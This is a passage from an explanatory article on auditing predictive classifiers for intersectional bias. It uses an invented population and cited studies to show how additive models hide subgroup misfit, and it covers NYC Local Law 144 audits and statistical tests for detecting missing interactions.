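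A more detailed calibration check can expose the misfit. Among women in the invented population, the outcome rate is 50% for those with a prediction of 36.8% and 20% for those with a prediction of 24.4%. An auditor who examined women at each predicted value would notice both errors, because each value belongs to a single racial group. But an auditor who sorted predictions into bands 20 points wide would put all 400 women in the 20% to 40% band, where the errors cancel. If the classifier also used income and age, the predictions for Black and white women would overlap, and even narrow bands would mix the two groups.

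On new data, the average errors are no longer exactly zero. In the insurance example, the Poisson regression's errors for women and men contributed 105 and 20 to the average error per claim in the test set. If the new people come from the same population, such differences from zero are due only to chance in the two samples and shrink as both samples grow, but the subgroup's error does not shrink.

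The cancellation also depends on the relative sizes of the subgroups. Suppose a second city has the same four outcome rates as the invented population, but equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The old classifier would underestimate the outcome rate by an average of 4.4 points for women and 3.3 points for Black people. A single-attribute audit would detect a problem, but the auditor would probably conclude that the classifier was wrong about women and Black people generally.

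### An auditor's model with the same terms

Some auditors look for patterns in the residuals by fitting a regression to them. If the regression has only an intercept and separate terms for sex and race, every coefficient will be zero on the training data. Least squares computes the coefficients from the sums of the residuals multiplied by each variable, and the score equations have already set these sums to zero. If the auditor adds the product of sex and race as a term, its coefficient is 27.5 percentage points.

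A logistic version of the audit fails for the same reason. Here the auditor starts from the classifier's log-odds and checks whether adjusting for sex and race would fit the outcomes better. Training has already found the best values for those terms, so the best adjustments are zero. An auditor who instead fits a new additive model to the same data will get the same coefficients as the classifier, which may look like independent confirmation.

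Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a predictor multiaccurate for a set of tests if its errors average to nearly zero when multiplied by any test in the set. A test can be as simple as a variable that is 1 for women and 0 for men. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) notes that minimising squared or logistic loss over weighted sums of the tests produces such a predictor. An additive logistic regression trained on sex and race is therefore multiaccurate for sex and race.

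The property extends to every weighted sum of the tests. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) proves that if each test gives an average error of at most α, a weighted sum gives at most Bα, where B is the sum of the weights' absolute values. When α is zero, no choice of weights can reveal an error. However, *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) notes that multiaccuracy brings predictions close to the truth only within the span of the tests, which is the set of functions that can be written as weighted sums of them. If the tests are an intercept, a term for women and a term for Black people, no weighted sum equals 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else.

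The audit misses the subgroup because of the variables the auditor chose, not because it uses a linear model. Kim and colleagues' main audits used a form of linear regression on compressed versions of face images, and the largest errors they found after one round of corrections were for darker-skinned women. A more flexible search of the residuals can also find the subgroup, although a decision tree that chooses one split at a time may stop too early, as in the crossed case.

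### False positives and false negatives

None of these proofs applies to audits of error rates. The score equations constrain the sum of the residuals over everyone in a group. A false positive rate leaves out everyone who had the outcome, and it depends on a threshold. The additive model's false positive rates in the invented population change completely with the threshold:

| Threshold | People marked as positive | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
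|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All Black people | 17% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | Black women | 17% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 40% | Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a decision threshold of 25% or 30%, an audit by sex or race alone finds large gaps. But at 25%, men have a higher false positive rate than women, although Black women are the only group with a higher outcome rate. At 40%, all the gaps disappear, and the false negative rate is 100% in every group.

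A gap in error rates found by an auditor does not show that the classifier lacks an interaction term. At a threshold of 30%, a classifier that predicted all four rates correctly would flag every Black woman and nobody else, just as the additive model does, so the two would have identical error rates.

Gaps in error rates between groups often reflect differences in how common the outcome is. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a score departs further from equal error rates as its predictions improve. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) found that census subgroups in which the outcome was more common tended to have higher true positive rates (one minus the false negative rate), even when training included fairness constraints.

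The simulations in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* support this. Searches based on error rates located the affected subgroup more accurately as its outcome rate rose relative to others. A search that compared predicted probabilities with outcomes was accurate regardless of that difference. An auditor looking for a missing interaction therefore has good reason to compare probabilities with outcomes, although error rates may matter more to the people the classifier flags.

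### Outputs without outcomes

An auditor without outcome data can still examine the classifier's predictions for interactions. In an additive logistic regression, this search is bound to fail on the log-odds scale. The log-odds are b₀ + b₁ + b₂ for Black women, b₀ + b₁ for white women, b₀ + b₂ for Black men and b₀ for white men. Their interaction contrast is

(b₀ + b₁ + b₂) − (b₀ + b₁) − (b₀ + b₂) + b₀ = 0

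The classifier's contrast is zero regardless of the coefficients or the population's true rates. In the invented population, the contrast in the actual outcomes is 1.39. The auditor's result correctly describes the classifier's formula but provides no information about the people the classifier scores.

If the classifier uses other inputs too, the contrast is zero only when those inputs are equal across the groups being compared. For example, if income is an input and Black women's incomes are lower than the separate gaps for sex and race would predict, average log-odds can show an interaction. That interaction comes from the distribution of incomes, because the classifier has no term for Black women.

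Switching to another scale can produce a contrast that doesn't match the one in the outcomes. The contrast is 2.5 points in the additive model's predicted probabilities, compared with 30 in the outcomes. In the classifier's decisions, it is 100 points at a threshold of 30%, where the classifier marks every Black woman and nobody else, and zero at 40%. An intersectional audit of selection rates, such as the one New York City requires, can therefore find a severe disparity in an additive classifier's decisions without showing whether the classifier overestimates or underestimates the outcome rate for Black women.

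### Which outcomes to compare with

The examples above take the recorded outcomes as correct. Suppose again that the true rate is 20% in all four groups, and that biased record-keeping produced the 50% for Black women. The classifier and its predictions are the same as before, but the auditor's result now depends on which outcomes the audit uses:

| Subgroup | Prediction | Error against recorded outcomes | Error against true outcomes |
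|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 36.8% | 13.2 points too low | 16.8 points too high |
| Black men | 26.6% | 6.6 points too high | 6.6 points too high |
| White women | 24.4% | 4.4 points too high | 4.4 points too high |
| White men | 16.7% | 3.3 points too low | 3.3 points too low |

As in the Florida calculation, using the recorded outcomes reverses the apparent direction of the error for the affected subgroup. An auditor who relied on them might recommend raising Black women's predictions, which would increase the true error. Both figures for Black women differ from the 30-point error in the records.

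Using true outcomes also changes the results of the single-attribute audit. The average prediction for women is still 27.5%, as the score equations require, but their true rate is 20%, so the classifier overestimates their rate by 7.5 points. It overestimates the rate for Black people by 10 points and has no average error for men or white people. The auditor would detect bias despite the missing term, but could not tell that the problem in the records concerned only Black women.

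A flexible classifier that learned the recorded rates exactly would give the same four averages, because both classifiers match the recorded totals for each sex and each race. An auditor who compares only those averages therefore cannot tell the two classifiers apart, whichever outcomes the audit uses.

An auditor who has only flawed records, such as rearrests, can still make assumptions about how large the errors are. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines what an auditor can learn about risk scores like COMPAS from such assumptions, without assuming which people the errors affect.

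The same approach works for the invented population. The classifier's prediction for Black women would be exactly right if their true rate were 36.8%, meaning that record-keeping had multiplied the odds by about 1.7. If the factor is smaller, the classifier underestimates their true rate, and if it is larger, the classifier overestimates it. An auditor who cannot rule out a factor of 2 should not report the direction of the error as established.

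*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that if records contain more errors for one group than another, a classifier with equal error rates across groups on those records will have unequal true error rates. The inequality grows as the classifier gets better at predicting the flawed records.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Single-attribute audits can also miss a disparity that the classifier has learned in full. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for classifiers that appear fair for each group separately but treat some combination of attributes very differently. Its main example is the classifier described earlier, which marks every Black man and every white woman as positive, and nobody else.

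An additive classifier cannot score both Black men and white women above the threshold and both Black women and white men below it, because the scores of the first two groups have the same sum as those of the other two. The example therefore requires a classifier that can represent the interaction between race and gender.

Absorption requires a different audit from fairness gerrymandering because the classifier has learned something different. In the invented population, a single-attribute audit gives the same averages for the flexible and additive classifiers. Breaking down the flexible classifier's predictions by subgroup reveals the 50% for Black women without any outcome data. The same breakdown for the additive classifier reveals a weaker disparity spread over three groups, and the auditor needs outcome data to discover that the predictions are wrong.

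Both problems can occur in the same classifier, because a threshold can turn additive scores into decisions that single out one subgroup. Kearns and colleagues tested their method on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. They built the classifier from linear rules over 122 characteristics. Their auditor used linear regression on 18 characteristics, mostly racial, to search for subgroups with unusual false positive rates. The audit found disparities even though both the classifier and the auditor were linear. This is consistent with the limits of the proofs above, since the auditor examined decisions about low-crime communities, not residuals for all communities.

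Kearns and colleagues could remove the measured disparity entirely, but the error rate rose from about 12% to 21%. At the lower error rate, the largest disparity was about 0.025. Wang and colleagues object that this measure weights each subgroup by its size, so it protects the smallest subgroups least. A subgroup whose low-crime communities made up a tenth of the data could have a disparity of 0.025 with a false positive rate 25 percentage points from the average.

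### Flexible models and averages

Researchers often report results by only one attribute. Wang and colleagues examined 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms and found that only seven gave results for more than one. Two recent studies show what single-attribute averages can hide when the models are flexible enough to represent interactions.

*Intersectional Divergence* trained boosted trees to predict numerical outcomes, then compared the average size of the errors for white people with that for everyone else. In the income data, the comparison was between people who were neither Black nor Hispanic and those who were. A positive figure means larger errors for the first group:

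| Outcome | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk score | 1.0% | −1.4% | 13.9% |
| Income | 26.8% | 48.6% | −3.3% |
| Undergraduate grades | −14.1% | −16.3% | −12.8% |

In the COMPAS row, averaging almost hid the racial gap in error among women. Among defendants who were not white, the average error was 0.294 for men and 0.252 for women. Because men made up about 81% of this group, the combined figure was 0.286, close to the 0.289 for white defendants. But in the data on grades, the racial gap was similar for men and women, so an audit by race alone would have given an accurate impression.

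These figures measure the size of errors but not their direction, so they do not establish that the models were biased against anyone. Even the best possible model makes larger errors for a group whose outcomes vary more. This may explain much of the income result, since the men with the largest errors probably also had the widest range of incomes. The COMPAS comparison comes from a single split of the data, with about 370 women in the test set, and is given without a margin of error.

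In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted crime rates in the 34 wards of Bristol, England. Their records describe neighbourhoods, so they compared wards where a racial or religious group made up a high share of the population with wards where it made up a low share. A neural network's average error differed by only 0.04 crimes per 1,000 people between wards with high and low shares of African residents. They then split the wards by religion too. Among wards with a high share of African residents, the error gap between those with high and low shares of a religious group averaged 4.46. They concluded that the 0.04 gap had concealed severe unfairness.

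The first figure is a gap by race and the second is a gap by religion within some of the wards, so they are not directly comparable. Comparing only gaps by religion supports a similar but narrower conclusion. The gap between wards with high and low Muslim shares was 0.91 across the city, but 5.07 in wards with a high African share and 0.52 in the others. An auditor who looked only at the Muslim share would have missed most of the difference in wards with a high African share. However, with only 34 wards split four ways, some of the groups must contain very few. The results also cannot show how the model treats individual African Muslims, since the African and Muslim residents of a ward with many of both may be mostly different people.

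Neither study tests absorption. *Intersectional Divergence* did not include an additive model in this comparison, and Bo and colleagues left linear regression out of their fairness analysis because it predicted crime poorly. The studies do show that a single-attribute average can hide differences in error even when the model can represent interactions, so using a flexible model does not make such an audit sufficient.

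## Whether the bias is hidden, reduced or moved to other people

An audit may find little bias against a subgroup because the classifier has little. In the Florida experiment, the logistic regression learned only part of the bias planted in white women's records. One could argue that the missing product term protected these women, and that the audit found less bias because the classifier was less biased against them.

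Whether this is right depends on whether the records are accurate, and on what people gain or lose from a high prediction.

### If the records are wrong

Suppose every group in the invented population has a true rate of 20%, and biased record-keeping produced the 50% rate recorded for Black women. A classifier that copies the records predicts 30 too many positive outcomes, all among Black women. The additive logistic regression improves the prediction for Black women by lowering it from 50% to 36.8%, which removes 13 of the 30 excess positives.

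Those 13 cases remain in the predictions, however, because the predicted total still equals the recorded total. The predictions are now about 17 too high for Black women, 13 too high for both Black men and white women, and 13 too low for white men.

Spreading the error improves one common measure of accuracy, the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true rates, which falls from 0.0090 to 0.0047. An additive model fitted by least squares always reduces this distance if the true rates contain no interaction and the distortion does, because the fit discards exactly the part of the distortion that the model cannot represent. A developer who suspects that the records exaggerate differences between small subgroups therefore has a reason to leave product terms out. Wang and colleagues suggest deliberately having a model with few records of Black women learn some patterns from Black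 men, but only in very specific circumstances.

Squaring favours many small errors over a few large ones. The average absolute error rises from 3.0 percentage points for the copy of the records to 5.6 for the additive model, because the additive model is wrong about all 1,000 people rather than 100. The larger error can fall on people outside the affected subgroup, as it did on other women in the simplified Florida calculation with Δ = 2.

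### If the records are right

If Black women's true rate is 50%, a classifier that reproduces the records is right, and the additive model only adds error, predicting 37 cases among them instead of 50.

Underestimating Black women's risk may still benefit them. If the outcome is loan default and a lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, Black women will pay less than their risk would justify, while Black men and white women will pay more. If the outcome is hospital readmission, the underestimate puts Black women at a disadvantage. A hospital that divided nursing hours in proportion to predicted risk would give them 16% of the hours instead of 22%.

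Some decisions would be the same under either classifier. If the hospital filled 100 places in a care programme from the highest prediction down, Black women would get all of them. But an additive model can also change the ranking, as it did in the crossed case with unequal cells, where it gave Black women the lowest prediction.

### Ratios and a decision threshold

Dividing each group's rate by the rate for white men shows how much of the disparity remains. The last two columns show which people each classifier marks as positive at a threshold of 25%.

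| Subgroup | Ratio in the records | Ratio in the additive predictions | Copy of the records | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 2.5 | 2.2 | Marked | Marked |
| Black men | 1.0 | 1.6 | Not marked | Marked |
| White women | 1.0 | 1.5 | Not marked | Not marked |
| White men | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not marked | Not marked |

The ratio for Black women falls only slightly, because the prediction for white men falls too, from 20% to 16.7%. An auditor who compares the four cells can still see the disparity, because Black women have the highest predictions. But the auditor will probably misinterpret it as the product of separate race and sex effects, neither of which exists in the records, because multiplying the unrounded ratios for Black men and white women gives 2.3, close to the 2.2 for Black women.

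If the records are wrong, nobody's true rate exceeds 25%. The model that copies the records then wrongly marks 100 people, while the additive model wrongly marks 300. The additive model's lower prediction for Black women doesn't help them, and Black men are worse off. Its prediction for white women is only 0.6 percentage points below the threshold, so at a threshold of 24% it would mark 600 people.

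A threshold of 40% favours the additive model, which then marks nobody, fully protecting Black women without harming anyone else. But if the records are right and a mark brings extra care, none of the 100 Black women gets that care at this threshold, although 50 of them will return to hospital.

### Corrections by sex and by race

Absorption can also misdirect attempts to correct the bias. Suppose an organisation's records are wrong, and it fits the additive model to measure the bias. It then uses the model's odds ratios for sex and race to reweight the records, dividing the odds for every woman by 1.61 and for every Black person by 1.81.

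| Subgroup | True rate | Recorded rate | After correction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20% | 50% | 25.6% | 5.6 points too high |
| Black men | 20% | 20% | 12.2% | 7.8 points too low |
| White women | 20% | 20% | 13.4% | 6.6 points too low |
| White men | 20% | 20% | 20% | None |

The correction removes most of the error for Black women but introduces errors for 500 people whose records were accurate. It also leaves the interaction in log-odds at 1.39, because dividing the odds for everyone of one sex or race by the same number cannot change it. An audit that checked sex and race separately would make the correction appear to have worked, because the corrected rates are 16.5% for women and 17.4% for men, and 16.6% for Black people and 17.2% for white people.

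Adjusting the predictions can work better. An auditor who has the true outcomes could subtract the additive model's average errors, which are 7.5 points for women and 10 points for Black people. The predictions would then be 19.3% for Black women, 16.6% for Black men, 16.9% for white women and 16.7% for white men. If the auditor instead fits an intercept and both adjustments together on the log-odds scale, the predictions become 20% for everyone, because the model's error has the same additive form as the correction. Applying the same subtraction to a classifier that copied the records leaves 32.5% for Black women, 10% for Black men and 12.5% for white women. The additive model is easier to repair in this case, if the auditor has accurate outcomes and the true rates contain no interaction.

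If the records are right, the additive model's average errors by sex and by race are zero, so correcting for them would change nothing and the prediction for Black women would stay too low. An organisation might still subtract the 7.5 and 10 points to bring the groups' average predictions closer together. It would then predict 19.3% for Black women, whose actual rate is 50%. Kanubala and Valera warn that reporting subgroup disparities without considering their source can misdirect efforts to reduce them, and these subtractions would be an example.

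### Combined claims in court

Courts faced the limits of comparing one attribute at a time long before anyone audited a classifier. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), five Black women told the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri that the company's seniority-based layoffs perpetuated past discrimination against Black women. The court let them argue race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not the two combined. General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the court counted this against the sex discrimination claim, although those women were white. In a passage quoted by the Women's History Network, Judge Wangelin warned against new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw used the case as a central example in her 1989 article on intersectionality.

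Later US law has not always followed the decision. In 1980 a federal appeals court held, in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, that a Black woman could claim discrimination based on race and sex together. Kanubala and Valera report that legal frameworks in the United States and the European Union still often do not explicitly provide for intersectional claims unless they can be split into additive effects. They cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, in which the claimant alleged disadvantage from age and sexual orientation together. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the combined claim in 2016, holding that there is no separate category of combined discrimination when neither ground alone establishes discrimination.

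Absorption can change which claims are available under the 1976 reasoning. If an employer's past decisions disadvantaged only Black women, those women would have had difficulty bringing a claim. An additive classifier trained on those decisions could, at some thresholds, reject every Black applicant. The 1976 court was willing to consider a gap by race alone, so Black men would now have a claim too. However, the classifier's rejections would wrongly suggest that the employer's earlier decisions had also disadvantaged Black men.

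### New York City's impact ratios

Local Law 144, the New York City law behind the hiring audits described earlier, requires the combined comparison that the 1976 court refused to make. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors calculate impact ratios separately for each set of categories, so they compare combined categories only with each other.

To apply this to the invented population, suppose the outcome is leaving a job within three months, and an employer advances applicants whose predicted probability is below 25%. The impact ratios are then:

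| Category | Copy of the records | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Men | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Black people | 0.67 | 0 |
| White people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | 1.00 | 0 |
| White women | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White men | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratios for the combined categories of race and sex show which groups each classifier rejects. For the classifier that copies the records, the separate gaps for women and Black people come entirely from Black women. The additive model produces a gap by race but none by sex within either race. Without data on outcomes, however, an auditor cannot tell from these ratios that the additive model has extended a disparity affecting Black women to Black men.

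For tools that give applicants a score, the rule instead requires the auditor to calculate the share of each category scoring above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. If a lower predicted probability counts as a better score, only white men score above the median under the additive model. White women, Black men and Black women all have an impact ratio of zero, although their predictions range from 24.4% to 36.8%. Real scores take many more values, so the ratios would seldom be this extreme, but they still don't measure how far above or below the median someone scored.

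A low ratio for a combined category is not by itself evidence of an interaction. In the rule's "culture fit" example, the ratios are 0.82 for women, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. These ratios have different denominators because the highest-scoring category is men when applicants are grouped by sex, Hispanic applicants when they are grouped by race or ethnicity, and Hispanic men tied with Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men when they are grouped by both. The interaction contrast between Asian and white applicants is −38 percentage points, but its margin of error is about 48 points because each cell has only 12 to 20 people.

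### Published audits and enforcement

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They compared the ratios with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The law sets no minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by combined categories, not by sex alone.

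Chance would produce some of that pattern even if the combined categories revealed no hidden bias. Suppose 700 applicants are spread evenly over the rule's 14 combined categories, and each applicant has a 50% chance of selection. The lowest ratio would typically be about 0.6 among the 14 categories, but about 0.94 between the two sexes. The comparisons by race also have more categories than the comparisons by sex.

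Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. They calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if, for each ratio, all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question, compared with 28% if those applicants had the same makeup as the others. Some auditors used test data instead of real applicants, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot be used to measure how a classifier treats any subgroup.

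The number of published audits does not reliably show how many employers comply. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues repeat its warning that a missing report does not prove a violation, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools. When they wrote, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP.

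In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. The audit called it "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives figures from the Comptroller's audit. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. DCWP had received two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, and operators routed only three correctly.

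Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. The alert describes algorithmic decision-making as one of the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

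Stricter enforcement would not necessarily expose a misspecified classifier. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, DCWP invites complaints about employers that did not have an audit done, post a summary or give the required notices. An employer could meet all three requirements while using an additive classifier that rejects Black men because of a disparity among Black women, although other discrimination laws might still apply.

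## Diagnostics that compare predictions with outcomes

An auditor who has predictions, outcomes and group labels can check directly whether a model misfits a subgroup. A residual table needs a list of cells, a product-term test needs one named interaction, and a subgroup search needs only a list of attributes. Methods that require the auditor to specify less in advance can find more, but they need more data to distinguish real misfit from chance.

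### Residuals by cell

The simplest diagnostic is a table with one row per cell. The auditor adds up the predicted probabilities of the cell's members and subtracts the total from the number who had the outcome to get a residual. If the predictions are right and the classifier was not trained on these people, the residual's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over the cell's members, where p is a member's predicted probability.

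Suppose the additive logistic regression fitted to the invented population scores 1,000 new people, and the cell sizes and outcomes turn out the same:

| Subgroup | Predicted | Observed | Residual | 95% range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 36.8 | 50 | +13.2 | ±9.5 |
| Black men | 53.2 | 40 | −13.2 | ±12.2 |
| White women | 73.2 | 60 | −13.2 | ±14.6 |
| White men | 66.8 | 80 | +13.2 | ±14.6 |

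The residuals for white women and white men could each easily be due to chance. The alternating signs are much stronger evidence, because adding the residuals for Black women and white men and subtracting the other two gives 52.7, about four times its standard deviation.

The same residuals would be even less likely to arise by chance on the training data, because fitting makes residuals sum to zero within each sex and each race. This constraint reduces the standard deviation for Black women from 4.8 people to 3.1. An auditor who applied the standard deviation formula for new people to training records would understate the evidence of misspecification.

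Some cells are too small to show a statistically significant gap between predictions and outcomes. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates a similar limit for decision rates. If a classifier refuses 90% of a population, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before its disadvantage is statistically significant. The same arithmetic applies to residuals. If a classifier predicts a 90% probability for everyone in a 35-person cell and all of them have the outcome, that result would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. The square-root formula is also unreliable for small cells. Ferrara and colleagues use a normal approximation only when at least 30 people received each decision both inside and outside the subgroup, and otherwise use a Bayesian calculation.

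Large tables have the opposite problem, which is false alarms. The diabetes data that Herlihy and colleagues used has 32 cells. If the cells are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, an accurate classifier has about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a residual has to exceed 3.2 standard deviations to be flagged. The residual of 2.7 for Black women above would no longer be flagged.

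In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) offer less conservative corrections and distinguish two tasks. Certifying that a model performs adequately requires bounds that hold for every subgroup at once. Cherian and Candès compute these bounds by repeatedly resampling the audit data and recording how much the subgroup estimates vary together. In one synthetic test, their nominal 90% bounds held in 84% of trials with 100 records and in about 90% with 1,600. An auditor who only flags subgroups for further study can accept some mistakes, so for that task they limit the expected share of flags that are false.

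The flagging method was applied to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, allowing 10% false flags. It flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25 as having a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. When used to find groups in which unusually few of the people marked high-risk were arrested again, it flagged women, women under 25, and white women under 25. These groups are nested, so the result does not show that the combination of race and sex matters beyond sex and age.

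### Testing one named interaction

An auditor who suspects a particular combination can use a likelihood-ratio test, which involves fitting the logistic regression with and without the product term and doubling the difference in log-likelihood. If there is no interaction, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the invented population it is 18.2, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 50,000 samples.

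The score test needs only the model without the product term. It checks whether the residuals would push the missing coefficient away from zero. With two attributes of two values each, the statistic is

K² × Σ 1/[np(1 − p)]

where K is the residual total for Black women, and n and p are each cell's size and predicted probability. This also comes to 18.2. The two tests usually agree closely in large samples.

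To audit someone else's classifier on new data, the auditor takes the classifier's log-odds as a fixed starting point and estimates adjustments for sex, race and their product. The auditor needs to test all three, because testing the product adjustment alone can miss large errors. If the true rate is 20% in every cell, for example, adjustments for sex and race are enough to correct the additive model, as shown earlier. The product adjustment is then zero, even though the model's prediction for Black women is almost 17 percentage points too high.

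The test's main weakness is low power, meaning a low chance of detecting an interaction that exists. The standard error of the estimated product coefficient is roughly

√ Σ 1/[nr(1 − r)]

where r is each cell's outcome rate. The sum runs over all four cells, so one small cell can make the whole estimate imprecise. The next table keeps the other three cells of the invented population as they are, with rates of 20%, and varies the number and outcome rate of Black women. It gives the approximate chance of detection at the 5% level:

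| Black women in the data | Their rate is 50% | Their rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 35% |
| 400 | Over 99% | 48% |

A rise from 20% to 30% among 100 Black women would usually go undetected. If all 400 women in the population had that higher rate, a test of the main effect for sex would detect the increase about 95% of the time. Recruiting more Black women has a limited benefit because the estimate also depends on random error in the other three cells.

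A non-significant result is weak evidence that a classifier needs no product term. With 100 Black women and a rate of 30%, the margin of error for the coefficient is about ±0.67, which is larger than its true value of 0.54. Reporting this margin is much more informative than reporting only that the result was not significant.

An auditor with a list of suspected interactions can test them together. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that finds the strongest association between the model's residuals and any of the terms omitted from the model. The test then multiplies the residuals by random numbers many times to estimate how strong an association chance would produce. This procedure corrects for the number of terms tested, but it cannot detect an interaction that the auditor left off the list.

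### A flexible model for comparison

An auditor who does not know which interaction to test can train a random forest or boosted trees on the classifier's training data and compare the new model's predictions with the classifier's in each cell. If a forest learned the invented population's rates exactly, the differences would equal the additive model's errors, such as 13.2 points for Black women.

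Flexible models also fit noise, so some disagreement with the additive model is inevitable. The auditor can estimate how much by generating artificial outcomes from the additive model's predictions, retraining both models on them, recording the differences, and repeating this many times. The additive form is correct in these simulations, so any disagreement comes from noise. In the invented population, noise alone would typically make a comparison model that learned each cell's rate differ from the additive model by about three points for Black women. The actual difference is more than four times as large, and it would persist in a larger sample, whereas a difference due to noise would shrink.

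The auditor should also check which model's predictions are closer to the outcomes for people neither model was trained on. The forest may be the less accurate model, as in the Florida experiment, where its estimates were too extreme. A forest can also disagree with a logistic regression because the effect of age is curved, which is unrelated to race or sex. Boosted trees of depth one allow for curves but not interactions, so comparing them with deeper trees helps to distinguish curved effects from interactions.

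Janková and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. They split the data in half, fit a penalised logistic regression to one half and train a forest to predict its residuals. They then take the forest's predictions for the other half and remove the part that the original variables can explain additively. They check whether the remainder correlates with the residuals of a logistic regression fitted to that second half. If the additive model is right, the correlation should be no larger than expected by chance. They use separate halves because a forest can always find patterns in the residuals it was trained on.

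Their test usually had more power than the standard alternatives in simulations with 300 records and ten variables, where the model was missing either an interaction or a squared term. One of those alternatives was the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups people by predicted probability and compares predicted with observed totals in each group. It can miss errors in a subgroup because errors in opposite directions can cancel out among people with the same predicted probability.

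*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) introduces a related test for small subgroups. The auditor sets a tolerance, for example five percentage points, and tests whether predictions are off by more than that for anyone. The auditor uses part of the audit data to train several models to predict the classifier's residuals, then sorts the people in the rest of the data from the largest predicted residual to the smallest. For each person in turn, the auditor adjusts the actual residual for the tolerance, multiplies it by the predicted residual, and adds the result to a running total. If a misfitted subgroup exists and the models have detected it, the total climbs steeply and then levels off or falls. The test statistic is the total's highest point, and simulated outcomes show how high it would get by chance alone. The position of the peak suggests how large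 the subgroup is.

The tolerance is necessary because, with enough data, a test with zero tolerance would reject almost any real classifier. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defines strong calibration as predictions that match the observed rate for every combination of predictor values, and describes it as practically unachievable.

Feng and colleagues tried their test on a logistic regression that wrongly assumed linear effects on the log-odds. The test detected the misfit more often than the four alternatives at every sample size and tolerance, and the tests that grouped people only by predicted probability did worst. Among the comparison models, random forests were usually the best at finding the regression's errors. They were much less useful for auditing another forest, because that classifier had already captured the patterns that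 forests find easily. Kernel logistic regression found more of the remaining errors. An auditor should therefore use several types of comparison model, including at least one unlike the classifier.

The researchers also audited a forest that predicted whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would die within a year. They trained it on 250,000 patients and used between 4,000 and 8,000 others for the audits. The test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. Further plots showed that the forest underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. This misfit involved a combination of two characteristics that the forest was flexible enough to represent.

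The test can detect only subgroups that its residual models learn. Additive residual models, for example, would miss an interaction. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, therefore overstates what the test covers when it describes the test as checking all subgroups in the audit data, while rival methods check a list of subgroups.

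### Searching for the subgroup

Bias Scan, the method used in the Florida experiment, names the affected subgroup instead of only reporting that one exists. Its score for a subgroup S is the largest value, over all factors q, of

log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if person i had the outcome, pᵢ is the predicted probability and the sums run over S. Here q is the single factor that multiplies everyone's predicted odds. The auditor searches for underestimates by requiring q to be above 1, or for overestimates, as in the Florida experiment, by requiring it to be below 1.

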